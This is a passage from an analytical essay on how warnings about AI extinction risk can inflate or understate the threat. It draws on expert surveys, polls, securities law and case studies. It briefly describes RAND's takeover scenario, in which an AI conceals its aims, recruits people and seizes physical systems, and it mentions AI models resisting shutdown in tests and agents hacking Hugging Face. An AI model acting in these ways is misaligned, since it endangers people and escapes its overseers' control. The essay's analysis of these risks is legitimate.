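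Part of the explanation may be that scientists fear raising a false alarm more than understating a danger. In February 1992 NASA warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Yet the science behind the warning had been sound, and a hole comparable to some over Antarctica did open in the Arctic in 2011.

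Brysse and colleagues ask what credibility is for if scientists protect it by keeping quiet about real hazards. The question is fair, but their evidence for a general bias toward understatement is mixed. The IPCC's first report overestimated both warming and sea-level rise. RealClimate (2019) doubts the thesis and argues that the examples show a preference for things scientists can calculate over things they can only describe. Emissions in the 2000s were following the highest scenarios of the time, which Brysse and colleagues also counted as a sign of understatement, but by 2020 that trend looked much less likely to last.

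If AI researchers understate the danger, readers would be right to adjust their published estimates upwards. But a campaigner shouldn't assume this and quietly raise the figure herself. She should give the published figure and explain why she thinks it is too low, so that listeners can judge her reasons and don't raise a figure she has already raised.

### Candour and caution in AI safety

Some people who work on AI safety think their colleagues understate the danger on purpose. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Leahy and Alfour describe people who privately believe that all progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence) should stop. These people think a halt is infeasible and fear they would lose influence by asking for one, so they publicly support milder measures, such as responsible scaling policies, under which companies promise to add safeguards as their systems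 become more capable. Leahy and Alfour themselves think there is "more than a 10% chance we all die" if progress doesn't stop, and they want everyone who agrees to say so.

They say that hiding one's beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people is lying. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this is misleading, not lying. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up, dismisses such replies as disappointing. The same reader made a better point about compromise. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as she doesn't hide her preference. A researcher can therefore support a scaling policy while saying that she would rather stop. But she misleads people if she lets them think the policy makes her feel safe.

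The cautious side is right to worry about reputation, because a researcher who loses hers can't warn anyone effectively. But that worry only justifies declining to give a number, or giving one and saying how uncertain it is. If she believes the risk is 30 percent and says 3, she misleads her audience as much as someone who believes 3 and says 30.

Even if every researcher who speaks is candid, the public can get an inaccurate picture of what researchers think. Suppose that 20 out of 100 researchers put the risk at 50 percent and the other 80 put it at 2 percent, for a mean of 11.6 percent. If half of the worried researchers and a tenth of the others speak out, the public hears ten people say 50 percent and eight say 2 percent, a mean of nearly 29 percent. If two of the worried researchers and forty of the others speak out, the mean is about 4 percent. Leahy and Alfour's rule would produce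 a fair picture only if researchers who think the danger is small followed it too, and they have less reason to raise the subject.

### Is the public complacent?

The remaining defence of one-sided emphasis is that people worry too little, so a message that leans towards alarm brings them closer to the truth. In principle, a listener who thinks the risk is zero might end up with a more accurate estimate after hearing a slanted case than after hearing none. But this defence works only if the public does underestimate the danger and the message doesn't make people overestimate it.

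Recent polls of Americans make the first requirement doubtful. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, collects several of them. In October 2025, almost a year before Coxon's resignation, YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53 percent answered "somewhat" or "very" likely. In mid-September 2026, days after he resigned, Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico. In that poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity:

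| Risk that AI will someday destroy humanity | Share of American adults |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Significant | 20% |
| Moderate | 26% |

The two polls asked different questions and offered different answers, so they can't support SmarterArticles' conclusion that the September warnings raised belief in the danger. "Almost certain" is harder to misread than "moderate," which can't be converted into a percentage. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only about one researcher in twenty put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 70 percent or more. Although the survey and the polls asked different questions, a much larger share of the public than of researchers seems to be close to certain.

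The public is also divided. Over a third of those polled did not report even a moderate risk, and some of them may well be complacent. A one-sided warning could correct their view, but it would also reach the 17 percent who already think destruction is almost certain, and worrying them more would probably make them less accurate. An advocate could cite complacency to justify such a warning to an audience she knows is dismissive, but hardly in a post that millions of people will read.

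The public may be complacent in another way, because SmarterArticles points out that these majorities have produced little action. About 300 people joined a London march in February 2026 that its organisers called the largest protest yet on AI safety. The blog also notes that AI was not among the sixteen worries in Gallup's March 2026 survey, but this is weak evidence because people couldn't choose an answer that Gallup hadn't offered. The march is also weak evidence about Americans, 48 percent of whom told Public First that AI development should pause, compared with 31 percent who wanted it to carry on.

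If people think the danger is real but give it low priority, telling them it is more likely addresses the wrong belief. They might never have considered how a modest probability of disaster could outweigh more familiar problems, or they might see nothing useful they could do. An advocate can give them the expected-loss argument using the probability she believes, and tell them which policies she thinks would reduce the risk.

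## At what point does one-sided messaging become threat inflation?

To show that a warning about AI inflates the threat, a critic needs a disinterested analysis to compare it with, but worried and unworried researchers don't agree on one for the risk of extinction. This difficulty extends beyond AI. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the causes that scholars consider plausible, describes "deep uncertainty and methodological challenges" in the study of human extinction as a whole.

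### Where could a baseline come from?

Pooled expert estimates, the obvious benchmark for exaggeration, differ by a factor of more than twenty. Superforecasters in 2022 gave a median of 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100, while AI researchers in December 2024 gave 10 percent for extinction or disempowerment. The broader outcome explains part of the gap. If a campaigner's audience leaves a meeting thinking that the chance is 5 percent, she has overstated the danger thirteenfold relative to the superforecasters' figure but understated it by half relative to the researchers'. Neither group's estimate is an ideal benchmark, because AI researchers have a professional stake in the technology and superforecasters earned their reputation on events that happen often enough for someone to check the forecasts.

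A warning can still be inflated despite this disagreement. No pooled figure supports an audience's belief that extinction is almost certain. Even attendees of the February 2026 summit on existential risk gave a mean of only 34 percent for the broader outcome. A critic can fairly safely call a warning inflated if it leaves people with an estimate above every serious pooled figure. If their estimate falls between those figures, the critic has to argue for one figure over the others.

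The closest thing to a disinterested analysis is probably the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had full discretion over the text and recommended no policies. Their senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton as well as Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer AI Impacts' survey because he found it slanted towards doom. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic commented on a draft, but the writers decided which comments to accept.

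Bengio and colleagues write that a clear understanding of the risks will let institutions act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". They separate risks that already cause documented harm from those that are more uncertain but could be severe. Extinction can only belong in the second group. A campaigner who presents extinction as an established prospect therefore goes beyond the evidence they describe, and a lobbyist who says that international experts have dismissed all the uncertain dangers contradicts them. The distinction helps a critic catch false certainty, but not decide whether a 2 percent or 20 percent estimate of extinction risk is too high.

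The baseline also dates quickly. The report appeared five months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves fast while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Any baseline for AI will probably lag behind the systems for the same reason.

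Researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, took a different approach in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove themselves wrong. They didn't ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. They examined three means:

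- Nuclear war would probably fall short. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, people are too dispersed for the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone.
- Disease was a plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that was nearly 100 percent lethal. The AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
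- Ordinary climate change would not be enough, because people could move as far as the poles. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would be enough, and that is less than the mass of plastic people make each year.

Vermeer concluded that it would be very hard but not impossible for an AI to kill everyone. The AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. His team thinks the AI would fail if it didn't do all four.

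Turning this into a probability takes four more guesses. If each requirement has a 20 percent chance of being met and they are independent, the chance of all four is

0.2⁴ = 0.0016,

or 0.16 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. They are unlikely to be independent, since an AI that could persuade people to help could also use them to gain control of physical systems, and this would raise the combined chance. A critic can therefore cite the RAND study against anyone who says that extinction would be easy, or that it is impossible, but hardly against anyone in between. Vermeer himself was sceptical of forecasts that put a probability on it. The study also doesn't cover permanent disempowerment, and it won't persuade readers who expect a superintelligence to invent a means that nobody has thought of.

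Gary Marcus would put the baseline risk for this decade at practically nothing. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon", though he thinks superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually. His best point is that he has never seen anyone explain with sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting humans gone to killing every one of them. Jacob Coxon partly concedes this. According to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*, Coxon wrote that he needs to "work on" explaining how it would happen and that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey.

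The missing step is a good reason to distrust high estimates for the next few years, but a weaker reason to put the risk at zero, because a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing how. A baseline for 2030 also can't show that an estimate for 2036 or 2100 is inflated.

In his newsletter Big Technology, Alex Kantrowitz calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and the percentages from AI company employees "guesswork", although he also says it would be unwise to discount their fears completely. If he is right, a speaker who quotes 10 percent as though someone had measured it exaggerates how precisely the risk is known. But nobody could show that 10 percent is too high either, because that would require a better estimate. Kantrowitz also calls the predictions "science fiction", which sounds like a low estimate of the risk, but he can't justify any estimate if the risk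 is unquantifiable.

### Comparing a message with its own source

A critic can often judge a message without a baseline for the actual risk. If the message relies on a study, survey or quotation, the critic can compare it with the source, and any important difference is a misrepresentation however dangerous AI turns out to be. For example, a critic can see that "this decade" is the wrong period for Evan Hubinger's 10 percent figure without deciding whether the figure is right.

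Coverage of the RAND study shows the same fault in a reassuring direction. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* said in its headline that AI "probably won't kill us all" and reported that Vermeer considered extinction "highly unlikely". In his own article, Vermeer called extinction very hard to bring about and wrote, "It is not absurd to say it could." Something difficult can still be likely. Landing people on the Moon was extremely difficult in 1965, but anyone who knew how much money and effort was going into it had reason to expect success. The probability of extinction depends partly on whether an AI tries to cause it, a question RAND had deliberately set aside.

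ConsumerAffairs did report the finding correctly, as "possible but extremely difficult", in a summary point under the headline. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) also described difficulty as probability, calling extinction by AI acting alone "currently unlikely", but it kept the conditions. According to the article, AI could still cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

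Gulf News reports that RAND concluded AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the command systems have strict safeguards. The RAND researchers added that this could change if AI became part of the decision chain or gained unauthorised access. A lobbyist who left out "at present" would present a finding about current safeguards as a permanent guarantee.

Comparing a message with its source does not reveal a problem when the message faithfully summarizes a bad survey, and it is impossible when a speaker gives only her own opinion.

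### Inflating without misleading, and the reverse

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that everyone agreed on a baseline of 5 percent.

Suppose a researcher tells a conference that she puts the chance of extinction from AI at 40 percent. She explains her reasoning, says that most of her colleagues give far lower figures, and names an experiment that would change her mind. Her listeners' estimates rise from about 5 percent to 15 percent. If threat inflation means raising concern above its baseline, regardless of intent, then she has inflated the threat, even though she hasn't misled her listeners about the evidence, her colleagues' views or her own.

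Suppose a campaigner meets a councillor who puts the chance at one in ten thousand. She tells him that "some experts put the risk at 50 percent", knowing that only six of the 200 experts in her survey did. He discounts what she says and raises his estimate to 4 percent. That is much closer to 5 percent than his first estimate, so she hasn't inflated the threat. But he now wrongly believes that 50 percent is a normal view among experts.

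His improved estimate rests on a mistake, so it may not last. If he learns about the other 194 experts, he may go back to one in ten thousand and distrust the next campaigner too. He could also do harm with the false belief, for example by telling the rest of the council that experts are evenly split on whether humanity will survive. If the campaigner had told him that the median was 5 percent, he might have reached the same estimate for a reason that would still hold after he checked it.

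Outside the example, she would also have to know the baseline to know that her half-truth moved him towards the right answer, and nobody has agreed on one. She may have good reasons to believe it is high, but then she could give him those reasons.

### Fair statements and an unfair sum

A campaign can leave people with a false picture even if every statement in it is fair. Suppose researchers publish twenty findings about the danger from AI in a year. Ten are worrying, and each should multiply a reader's estimate of the odds of catastrophe by 1.5. The other ten are reassuring, and each should divide it by 1.5. Someone who reads all twenty should end up with the same estimate she started with.

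A campaign group reports only the ten worrying findings, with every caveat in place. A subscriber who starts at 1 percent moves to about 1.5 percent after the first post, just as she should. After ten posts her odds have grown by

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58,

and she puts the chance of catastrophe at about 37 percent.

Each post would pass a fact-check on its own, and a reader can see the problem only by comparing the posts with the ten findings the group left out. This selective pattern resembles the run of worst-case assertions that Kaufmann looked for in the debate over Iraq, and a critic can detect it without knowing how dangerous AI is. If the group had picked ten of the twenty findings at random, it would have had a 1 in 184,756 chance of picking all the worrying ones.

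Coverage can become one-sided without anyone choosing that outcome. Ten newspapers might each accurately report the week's most frightening study and together leave their readers badly informed. Kantrowitz complains that only two opinions now reach the public: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that such warnings are marketing. No single editor could have produced or prevented that result. A campaign group, however, can see everything it publishes and can adopt a rule in advance, such as reporting every survey with more than 500 respondents, whatever the answers are.

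### What the law counts as misleading

American judges have had to decide when true statements mislead, often in disputes about the sale of shares. One example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil containing nearly 3 percent sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency set a sulphur limit of 0.5 percent for ships' fuel, to apply by 2020. Macquarie's offering documents didn't discuss the limit. In 2018 the company announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41 percent. An investor sued under a rule that forbids omitting a material fact when the omission makes "statements made" misleading.

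The justices held unanimously that this rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions, in which a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no special meaning. Investors therefore have to identify a statement by the company that the omission made misleading. Even a separate legal duty to disclose a fact doesn't turn silence about it into a half-truth.

By this reasoning, a campaign group that never mentions expert opinion commits a pure omission, whereas one that says "some experts put the risk at 50 percent" tells a half-truth. Context can also give silence a meaning. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's note *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"* quotes the opinion as describing circumstances that "do not give any particular meaning to that silence". If a newsletter usually reports every survey, its silence about one does have a particular meaning.

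Expert estimates are opinions, so a more useful ruling for judging them is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law, and the government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. Investors sued under a part of securities law that doesn't require them to prove intent to deceive, so the justices had to consider what a reasonable reader would understand rather than what the company intended.

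They ruled that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. Someone who says "I believe" admits that she could be mistaken. But an opinion can still get a company into trouble if:

- the speaker doesn't hold it;
- it contains a false fact, as when an executive says she believes her televisions have the sharpest picture "because we use a patented technology" and the company uses no such thing;
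- it omits facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from it, for instance that nobody at the company had looked into the question.

But the U.S. Supreme Court also said that a speaker doesn't mislead people merely by omitting a fact that cuts against her opinion, since a reasonable investor doesn't expect every fact to support it. In passages of the ruling that White & Case, another law firm, quotes, the Court adds that readers must take hedges and disclaimers into account, and that identifying a misleading omission is "no small task for an investor".

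Suppose a safety researcher says, "I put the chance of extinction at 30 percent." Under *Omnicare*, she doesn't have to list every reason for optimism. But if she took the number from a podcast and never thought about it again, she misleads her listeners, who will assume that a safety researcher has worked on the question. If she adds "because AI models resist being switched off in most tests", a fact-checker can compare that claim with the tests. A campaigner who quotes other people's estimates is in a different position, because the campaigner is reporting facts about what experts believe.

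The US Federal Trade Commission judges whether an advertisement is deceptive by its net impression, meaning what reasonable consumers take from it as a whole. An advertisement can therefore be deceptive even if every sentence in it is literally true, and advertisers can't rely on small print to correct a false impression. If an advertisement is aimed at a particular group, the Commission considers how reasonable members of that group would understand it. The deception must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use the product.

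None of these rules covers an ordinary public warning about AI. Securities law protects investors, the Commission protects consumers, and the American constitution protects political speech much more strongly than advertising. That difference makes sense because a government that could punish misleading warnings about an industry could also use that power to silence the industry's critics. The legal ideas are useful for judging whether a warning misleads, but not for deciding whether to prosecute anyone.

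Securities law gives AI companies that sell shares an incentive to mention even remote dangers, since investors may sue over a serious one that a company left out. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, reports that Anthropic plans to warn potential investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Securities law would apply to that warning, so a campaigner who quoted it as proof that Anthropic expects a catastrophe would be omitting a legal reason for including it.

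### A test for one-sided warnings

No court or regulator has a test for one-sided warnings about extinction. The following one is a synthesis of these legal ideas with the research on how audiences reason, and has no official standing:

1. What does a typical member of the audience conclude from the whole message?
2. What would she conclude if she also knew the relevant facts that the speaker left out?
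3. Is the difference big enough to change a decision, such as how she votes or whether she supports a pause in AI development?
4. Did the format promise balance?

One-sided messaging becomes threat inflation when the omitted facts would have left the audience less worried, by enough to change a decision. This test compares the audience's conclusion with the one it would have reached from the fuller account, because there is no baseline for how worried it should be. Suppose a campaigner's selection of survey results raised a complacent councillor's estimate of the risk from one in ten thousand to 4 percent, and the full results might have raised it to 3 percent. She misled him about what the experts think, but her selection barely affected his concern. If he had gone from 5 to 20 percent, and the full results would have kept him at 5, her selection would have inflated the threat.

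How strictly critics should judge one-sided messaging depends partly on its format. Readers expect a leaflet to argue one side, but they expect an article called "What AI experts think" to give a fair sample, so they have less reason to wonder who is missing. Zeteo didn't present its list of nine worried experts as a poll. Days later, the site promised essays from "each side" of the dispute. Nate Soares argued that the threat was real, and Marx published a sceptical reply the next day, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. Soares could fairly leave out the opposing case because Marx was about to make it, though anyone who read only one of the essays got half of what the site had promised.

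An openly partisan format only partly excuses one-sided messaging, because many of Enke's participants failed to correct for selective evidence even when they knew how it had been selected. The test also can't detect an honest estimate that is too high, because no fact has been left out. Unless someone tries the message on real readers, a critic can only make an informed guess about what they would conclude.

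### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

Most readers will correctly conclude that many people who know AI well take the danger seriously. Some will also conclude that the signatories think extinction is likely, but the sentence gives no probability. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent could sign it sincerely, given how many people would die.

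The summary of Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* describes the companies as acknowledging "extinction risks comparable to nuclear war", but the article itself reports only that their chief executives wanted AI to rank alongside nuclear war. People can make two risks a priority without thinking them equally likely, but "alongside" is easy to misread as a claim that they are. Vermeer, for one, considers pandemics and nuclear war more real and tangible concerns than doom from AI.

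If readers learned that the signatories' estimates varied widely, few would change their minds about whether governments should give the risk some attention, which is all the signatories asked for. Readers also don't expect a list of signatures to be balanced, since they know that people who disagree don't sign. The statement therefore passes the test. It would fail if a campaigner quoted it to show that AI experts expect extinction or want development to stop, because she would be using it to support a decision that depends on probabilities the statement doesn't give.

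### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title has no "might" in it, so someone who sees it in a shop will conclude that they are sure. They do seem to be, although inside the book they limit the claim to superintelligence built with anything like current methods. A shopper who thinks "it" means the next chatbot will be mistaken, but can find out what "it" means by reading the rest of the cover.

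The title gives no overall probability of extinction, because that also depends on whether anyone builds a superintelligence. A reader who fully accepts the title and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that somebody will build one this century must put the chance of extinction this century at close to 60 percent, unless they expect extinction to come much later. The AI researchers in the December 2024 survey gave a mean estimate of 18 percent for a broader outcome than extinction. If they are anywhere near right, the title greatly inflates the threat for readers who believe it.

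The title still doesn't mislead readers in the way a half-truth would. Some might worry less if they knew that most researchers give much lower estimates, but the title doesn't claim to speak for researchers, and few people expect balance from the cover of a polemic. A critic has to answer the argument, as Marcus does. He credits the book as a call to take AI risk seriously, but finds its account of how AI would kill everyone unconvincing. A news headline that repeated the title without attributing it would be worse, because readers would mistake two people's thesis for reported fact.

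### Palisade's interviews

Palisade Research published its interviews with current and former AI company employees to bring their concerns directly to the public. According to SMARTmania, Palisade admits in its FAQ that its sample isn't representative and says that it broadly agrees with Coxon. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, tells viewers to be suspicious of what she says because the company pays her.

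A viewer who watches all twelve interviews will conclude that some well-placed people are very frightened, and nothing in the FAQ would change her mind. But she may also get a distorted idea of what a moderate view is. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* observes that next to Geoffrey Irving's coin-toss estimate, Neel Nanda's estimate of at least 10 percent almost passes for moderate. Ten percent was the median among the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, but in the interviews it looks like the optimistic end of the range.

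Whether this matters depends on the decision. A senator choosing whether to call insiders to testify needs to know only that some have serious concerns. If she is deciding how much to trust a company's assurances, she needs to know how common those concerns are among its staff, and she can't learn that from the interviews. They are an especially poor guide to opinion at Anthropic, where only one of the twelve interviewees had worked. She also can't tell what people said in the ten unpublished interviews.

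The website's name, frominside.ai, implies testimony from insiders rather than a representative sample of them. The interviews pass the test as testimony but fail it as evidence of what employees generally think. The note in the FAQ doesn't entirely solve this, because people who see a single clip on social media may never visit the site.

Another interview series kept its caveat closer to the results. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) says that everyone the interviewer approached was "at least somewhat bought into" the idea of existential risk from AI, and that the interviews aren't a scientific survey of a representative sample. Even so, a commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* warned against implying that the 17 participants represented the AI safety community, since most seemed to work for AI companies, the funder Open Philanthropy, or its close allies and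 grantees. Palisade could go further by opening each video with one sentence: "We found these people through our own contacts, and they are more worried than most."

### Quoting only the lowest estimates

Suppose an industry group publishes a leaflet called "What the experts really think about AI". It says that forecasters with outstanding records put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and that only 3 percent of AI researchers in a large survey named existential risk as their main concern. Both figures are real and accurately quoted. A typical legislator would conclude that experts regard the danger as negligible.

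The leaflet leaves out that specialists in the same forecasting tournament gave a median estimate of 3 percent, about eight times as high. It also leaves out that half of the researchers in a later survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment. With these facts, the legislator would probably conclude that experts are divided and that many see a serious risk. That could easily change her vote on whether companies must test their systems before release. The leaflet was also titled as an account of expert opinion in general, so she had no reason to expect only the views of the least worried experts.

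The leaflet fails every test, though by understating the risk rather than inflating it. It is as misleading as a leaflet that quoted only Irving and Marcus Williams under the same title, and the remedy for both is to add the other estimates. The industry group would also need to explain why its own figure is reassuring, since a 0.38 percent chance of extinction is an expected loss of about 31 million lives.
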